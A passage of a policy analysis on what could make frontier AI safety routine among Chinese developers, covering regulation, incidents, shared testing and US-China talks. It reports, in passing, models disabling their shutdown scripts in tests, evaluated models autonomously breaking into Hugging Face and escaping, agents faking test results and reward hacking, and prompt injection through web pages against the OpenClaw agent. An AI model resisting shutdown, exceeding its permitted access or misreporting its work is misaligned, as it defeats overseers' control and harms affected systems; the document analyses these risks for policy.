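No published figures show money or staff moving from frontier safety to robots. Most robot companies probably have little to move, because a maker of mechanical joints would not test language models for biological risks anyway. Robots and safety are more likely to compete for attention inside companies that work on both language models and robots, such as Google DeepMind, and inside the government. MIIT oversees CAICT, which tests language models for safety, and MIIT is now also responsible for 100 humanoid standards. Its experts could easily spend the next two years on robots.

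But some of the work serves both purposes. On November 30, the science ministry issued ethics guidelines asking developers to build robots so that people can take control of them and suspend, adjust or end what they are doing, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). Frontier safety researchers want people to have the same control over every advanced AI system. It is easier to provide in a robot, because a physical switch can cut power to the motors whatever the model does. DeepSeek's models could disable their shutdown scripts in tests because the scripts were only software.

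A physical off switch on a robot protects people only from that robot. If the model runs on a remote server, it can keep running after the robot stops, and it may be controlling thousands of other robots. Unlike a loose screw, a fault in the model would then appear in all of them at once.

Robots could also become part of the self-improvement that worries frontier researchers. Zhipu's chief executive has described a loop in which robots act, collect data and train a better model. In August, Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, spoke of letting robots evolve by writing their own code, according to Yicai. A company that tried this would need to check each new version for changes in its goals and its willingness to be stopped. The mandatory standards planned for chargers, wiring and emotional modes would not cover these checks.

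## What could make safety a routine part of AI engineering?

Safety work becomes routine when a developer does it for every important release without debating whether it is worth the time. Six things could make Chinese developers do it more consistently: customers who want reliable agents, accidents, pressure from buyers and foreign governments, binding law, cheaper testing, and agreements between rivals. Accidents have the best record so far of making a frontier developer change course. Chinese developers respond most reliably to their own regulator, but its demands have mostly been about content.

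### Customers who want agents that work

An agent that deletes files or fakes a test result is a broken product, so even a company with no interest in catastrophic risk has a reason to do some frontier safety work. DeepSeek's work on reward hacking is probably an example. According to AI Safety in China, Liu Liehong, who runs China's National Data Administration, has said that a well-built agent should be an "honest risk communicator" and not just a flashy tool that will do anything.

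Customers can punish only the faults they see. A business that gives an agent 10,000 tasks a day will see ten destructive actions a day if the agent makes one in every 1,000 tasks, and it can change supplier. If the rate is one in every 100 million tasks, the business might wait 27 years for the first case. But a developer whose agents handle 100 million tasks a day for all its customers would have one case every day. The developer can therefore learn about rare dangers long before any buyer does, and buyers have to trust it to tell them.

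Customers also have little reason to pay for refusals that protect someone else. In early 2026, the state think tank CAICT tested agents that run on users' own devices. AI Safety in China reports that these agents seldom produced harmful content, but many struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. We would expect this from companies that answer to a content regulator and to paying customers, since neither has pressed them hard to refuse malicious tasks.

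### Accidents

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face on their own while OpenAI was evaluating them. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident". Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, believed OpenAI had meant no harm, but found it "quite mind-blowing" that the models had acted autonomously. By late August OpenAI was calling the break-in a "warning shot", according to *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

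OpenAI then paused some of its training and built a new monitoring system. None of the other five forces is supported by such a clear case. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower development after several such escapes. Even so, another OpenAI agent escaped in September.

Companies seem to learn much less from other companies' accidents than from their own. Huawei's Eric Xu responded to American alarm about the risks of AI by suggesting that Chinese developers speed up until they could feel those risks too.

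China had its own warning from OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread quickly there in early 2026. On February 5, the industry ministry flagged certain versions as risky in its vulnerability database. In mid-March, CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, warned that attackers could hide instructions in web pages that make OpenClaw leak data. It also warned about malicious plugins and the agent misreading what its user wanted. A week later, the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" ("lobster" refers to OpenClaw), and the phrase drew more than a million views on the social network RedNote.

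The standards committee TC260 then drafted a guide to installing, using and removing OpenClaw, and the AI Industry Alliance began testing the cloud companies that host it. These measures were aimed more at people who run agents than at developers of the underlying models. AI Safety in China expected the episode to speed up national standards for agents, and in September TC260 did give agents their own risk category. Thirteen Chinese companies had already signed commitments on agent safety in early February, before most of the public alarm, so the developers' own promises should not be credited to OpenClaw.

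Developers also learn narrow lessons from accidents. After a data leak, engineers look for other leaks. What went wrong with OpenClaw would not lead a developer to test whether its model can help someone make a pathogen.

### Buyers, investors and foreign governments

Developers with customers abroad can lose them if buyers think a model is unsafe or if a foreign government bans it. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported on American companies' use of Chinese models. The committees had spent seven months seeking documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the coding tool Cursor. The committees found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones. Much of that use is hard to trace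 because a company can download a model, rename it and build it into another product.

The committees compare this with Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of network equipment. The House intelligence committee warned about both in 2012, but American carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying the equipment because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. The committees use this history to argue for acting sooner. It also suggests that warnings have little effect on buyers while the product is cheap and good.

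Hacking is one of the committees' main complaints. They point out that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model with a few thousand dollars of computing power. They also describe breaches at several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A developer can respond to such complaints by leaving hacking material out of its training data, as Moonshot did in October.

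But safety measures alone wouldn't fully satisfy the committees, which also object that Chinese developers answer to Beijing and copy American models. Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts its access to American technology, and publishing a system card wouldn't get it removed. Zhipu gains less from safety work if that work can't restore its American trade.

Foreign pressure probably works better when it focuses on a fault that the company can fix. The British and American institutes identified such a fault in Kimi K3's safeguards in July, though Moonshot acted on it only for its next model.

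Investors seem to have applied very little pressure. One exception is Zhang Hongjiang of the Chinese venture capital firm Source Code Capital, who wants the industry to put more resources into testing models' reliability and security rather than extending their capabilities, according to Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says*. There is no well-known case of an investor in a Chinese developer making funding conditional on a safety test.

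### What could AI law borrow from aviation?

Binding rules work on Chinese developers, since the internet regulator, CAC, requires companies with public chatbots to keep question banks. A similar law against severe harm might draw on Gong Ke's proposal in Hong Kong to treat AI like civil aviation.

*From digital to embodied intelligence* (Lin and Chen, 2026) describes Gong as a former president of the World Federation of Engineering Organizations. In October he told Caixin that developers shouldn't wait for absolute safety before moving forward. He wants them to build ethical rules into the engineering design and monitor a model throughout its life. A September editorial in Caixin's weekly magazine similarly argued that sound rules leave room for mistakes now and let AI advance further in the future.

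| Aviation | Nearest equivalent in AI | What AI lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator certifies each type of aircraft before it carries passengers | CAC approves chatbots before they open to the public | A required test for severe harm |
| Airlines and crews report accidents and near misses | Incident rules in China, California and the EU | A shared record of near misses that every developer can study |
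| Independent investigators publish the cause of a crash | METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in | Investigators with legal power to demand evidence |

**Certification** would be the hardest part to copy. Regulators expect an airliner's systems to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers calculate this rate because proving it by flying would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years for one aircraft. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours.

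*从二阶防控到四阶规避* (Weng, 2025) recommends similar methods for preventing AI's "Chernobyl accident". Weng, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, wants developers to set safety thresholds, plan for the worst case and build in redundancy. But AI safeguards often don't fail independently. Suppose a model fails to refuse 1 percent of attacks, and the filter in front of it also misses 1 percent. One attack in 10,000 gets through if their mistakes are unrelated, but one in 100 does if the same prompts fool both.

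A certificate also covers a fixed design. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays the same after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. A downloaded open-weight model stays the same only until someone retrains it. Anyone who makes a major change to a certified aircraft needs approval for it. A similar rule could cover a cloud company that retrains Kimi, but criminals would ignore it. Chinese developers also release so many models that a regulator would probably have to certify only the strongest.

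Aviation regulators haven't settled how much to trust AI either. The World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026) points out that they still have to decide what authority a pilotless air taxi should have to change its route in flight.

**Incident reporting** would be easier. Gizmodo compares today's AI companies with the early aviation industry, in which each company worked on safety alone and mostly reacted to its own mistakes. Airlines and regulators now look for dangers together in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, and AI companies could form a similar group. On October 13 about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to coordinate safeguards and incident reports for AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks, Caixin reports. With such a body, Moonshot or DeepSeek could learn from OpenAI's break-in without having one of its own.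 But companies will hide near misses if reporting them leads to fines and bad headlines, so the law would need to protect companies that report promptly.

**Independent investigation** has begun informally. In late August, METR published its findings on the Hugging Face break-in, but a non-profit can see only what a company agrees to show it. A Chinese investigator would face the same limit unless the law gave it access to logs and staff.

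An expert on AI governance told Caixin in July that people can also learn the value of recovery from aviation. The expert thought people should worry less about building a perfectly harmless model and more about how the whole system repairs itself after an accident. This advice makes sense for a hacked company, which can restore its data from backups, but much less sense for an engineered pandemic.

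Liability law could help by making developers pay for harm, but a developer can't pay more than it owns. If a company worth $5 billion has a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $50 billion of damage, the expected damage is $500 million, but the company's expected loss is at most $50 million. It therefore has only a tenth of the incentive it should have to prevent the damage.

Beijing might not need a new law to hold back a dangerous model. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* (July 2026) notes that Chinese developers are in regular informal contact with regulators and would probably seek informal approval before releasing a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos. Its writers disagreed about what Beijing would then do. One saw a 65 percent chance that ministries and trusted companies would get access first, while another thought the state would most likely keep the model secret.

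Zhipu provided a partial test within weeks. It staged GLM-5.3's release itself and then published the weights, so officials either accepted this or didn't intervene in time. One of the ChinaTalk writers pointed out that the people with enough expertise to brief the government have a stake in the AI industry. CAC would need its own technical staff to judge what developers told it.

### Tests that developers can share

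A company that wants to test for biological risks has to hire specialists, write the tests and find a safe way to run them. If nine developers each spent $5 million building much the same test, together they would spend $45 million on something one evaluator could build for $5 million and run on all their models. A shared test also makes it harder for a manager to argue that testing would take too long.

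DeepSeek and Tencent provide the best evidence that it matters whether outside organizations have tests and staff ready. When the two companies wanted evaluations for severe harm in autumn 2026, they hired organizations that already had both. We don't know whether either company would otherwise have built its own tests, but neither had published results from such evaluations before.

The state has also begun to offer more. In February CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark. However, AI Safety in China reports that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new list. CAICT also leaves the models' names out of its results, so a bad score can't embarrass a developer.

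In March TC260 set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. At its first meeting, Zhou told members to anticipate frontier risks and explore ways for countries to recognize each other's test results. If they did, a Chinese developer might satisfy regulators in Beijing and Brussels with one evaluation. TC260's published priorities for the year were more modest. They included agents, guardrails and AI companions, but no test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

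Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, have proposed a permanent center to assess open-source models. It would bring together companies, safety experts and regulators, and sort models into three tiers by how capable they are and how far they might spread. The center could provide a missing check if it tested models before developers published the weights.

Shared standards can also be used against competitors. Tsinghua CISS, a research center on international security, warns that whoever defines an "unacceptable risk" influences which companies and countries gain an advantage. For example, an American standard that treated all open weights as too dangerous would hurt Chinese developers most. Widely used tests also lose value over time, because developers can train their models to pass them.

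### Agreements between rivals

After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, their governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI. By the two leaders' next meeting, in September, fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Axios reported afterwards that the United States had announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's name for AI.

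The leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen added little. Thorbecke reports that China's official account had one line on AI safety, about better communication and keeping AI under human control. Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" without describing any. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed not to let AI take major military actions autonomously, which Thorbecke considers the lowest imaginable bar.

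The incident channel could still be useful. If an escaped American AI agent broke into a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing might mistake the break-in for an attack by the US government, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. But the channel would help only after an accident, and it gives developers no new reason to test their models.

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks from its own AI to protect its own people, whatever the other country does. The two would share warnings about new threats, as well as methods of testing for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control. American officials could also learn from China's experience of registering and testing models.

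Sheehan's plan doesn't depend on trust, because if Chinese officials say they take a risk seriously, the Americans can ask detailed questions and soon find out whether anyone has thought about it. This could help because each side otherwise tends to assume that the other is skipping safety work, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model such expectations can keep a race going. But evidence that a rival is testing its models doesn't show that it is slowing down, so the plan would do more to encourage testing than to slow development.

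Sheehan would refuse to trade looser chip controls for Chinese promises on safety, because he thinks half-hearted work done as a concession would fail. Goldstein and Salib are more willing to bargain. They argue that China will never accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to use the threat of throttling China's AI progress to get a mutual deal. That threat might produce a longer slowdown than Sheehan's exchanges could, but it would confirm Beijing's suspicion that American talk of safety is a way to hold China back.

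Scientists have found it easier to agree. In April, Bengio, Andrew Yao and others met in London and signed a statement on AI-driven attacks. They warned that groups with limited technical skill might master some state-level hacking methods within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Thorbecke quotes Zhipu's Tang Jie as saying that making recursive self-improvement safe will take international cooperation. Still, there is no sign that any developer has changed a release because of the two governments' talks.

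### Can safety work make models more capable?

Some safety techniques, such as training a model to follow instructions, also make the model more capable. A team that works out how to test for a dangerous skill may also learn how to build that skill into a model. If such work speeds up the race, it could leave everyone less safe.

Sheehan thinks the balance between safety and capability gains matters. He would want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made its models 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. This judgment can be checked using Jensen and colleagues' θ, the steepness of the safety-performance tradeoff. If "25 percent safer" means that the odds of avoiding disaster rise by a quarter, and θ is 2, the extra capability offsets some of the gain, but the odds still improve by about 20 percent. The technique would do more harm than good only if the tradeoff were extremely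 steep, with θ above 11.

This calculation leaves out how people respond to a better model. If a technique halves an agent's failure rate and companies then give the agent ten times as many tasks, the number of failures rises fivefold. Reliability work carries this risk more than other safety work because its purpose is to make people comfortable giving agents more to do. Removing hacking material or testing for biological risks gives customers no comparable reason to use a model more. Developers whose safety work is mainly making agents reliable should therefore also limit what those agents can access.

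### What moved the Chinese developers, and would it last?

The dates rule out several explanations for the changes of autumn 2026. Zhipu announced its staged release on August 14, before the September summit, TC260's new framework and the House report. Moonshot and Tencent also acted before the House report, and no Chinese law required them to. DeepSeek's assessment came out in late November, but it covered an August model, and DeepSeek must have commissioned it some time earlier.

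Customers' demand for reliability doesn't explain much either, because it wasn't new and most of the new measures were meant to reduce hacking. The models' growing skill at hacking is still the most likely explanation. The Hugging Face break-in may have added to the developers' worry, and outside evaluators then made it easier for DeepSeek and Tencent to act on it. None of these companies has published the discussions behind its decision.

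If Chinese developers caught up with the Americans, they would probably keep the safety work that customers notice, because those customers would otherwise switch to a rival. They might also keep outside tests that take a few days, especially if they had published results before and buyers would wonder why they had stopped. They would be less likely to keep removing hacking data from training, because a company that falls behind on coding tests will be tempted to put the data back, and they would give up long delays for safety before anything else.

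A closer race would make accidents more likely, but it would also give companies more to lose by admitting them. Legal duties would withstand that pressure better, at least within one country, because every domestic rival would bear the same burden. China could require all nine developers to test their strongest models before publishing the weights, and none could gain an advantage by skipping the test. Officials would find it harder to make a company hold back a model that failed if an American model with the same abilities were already on sale.
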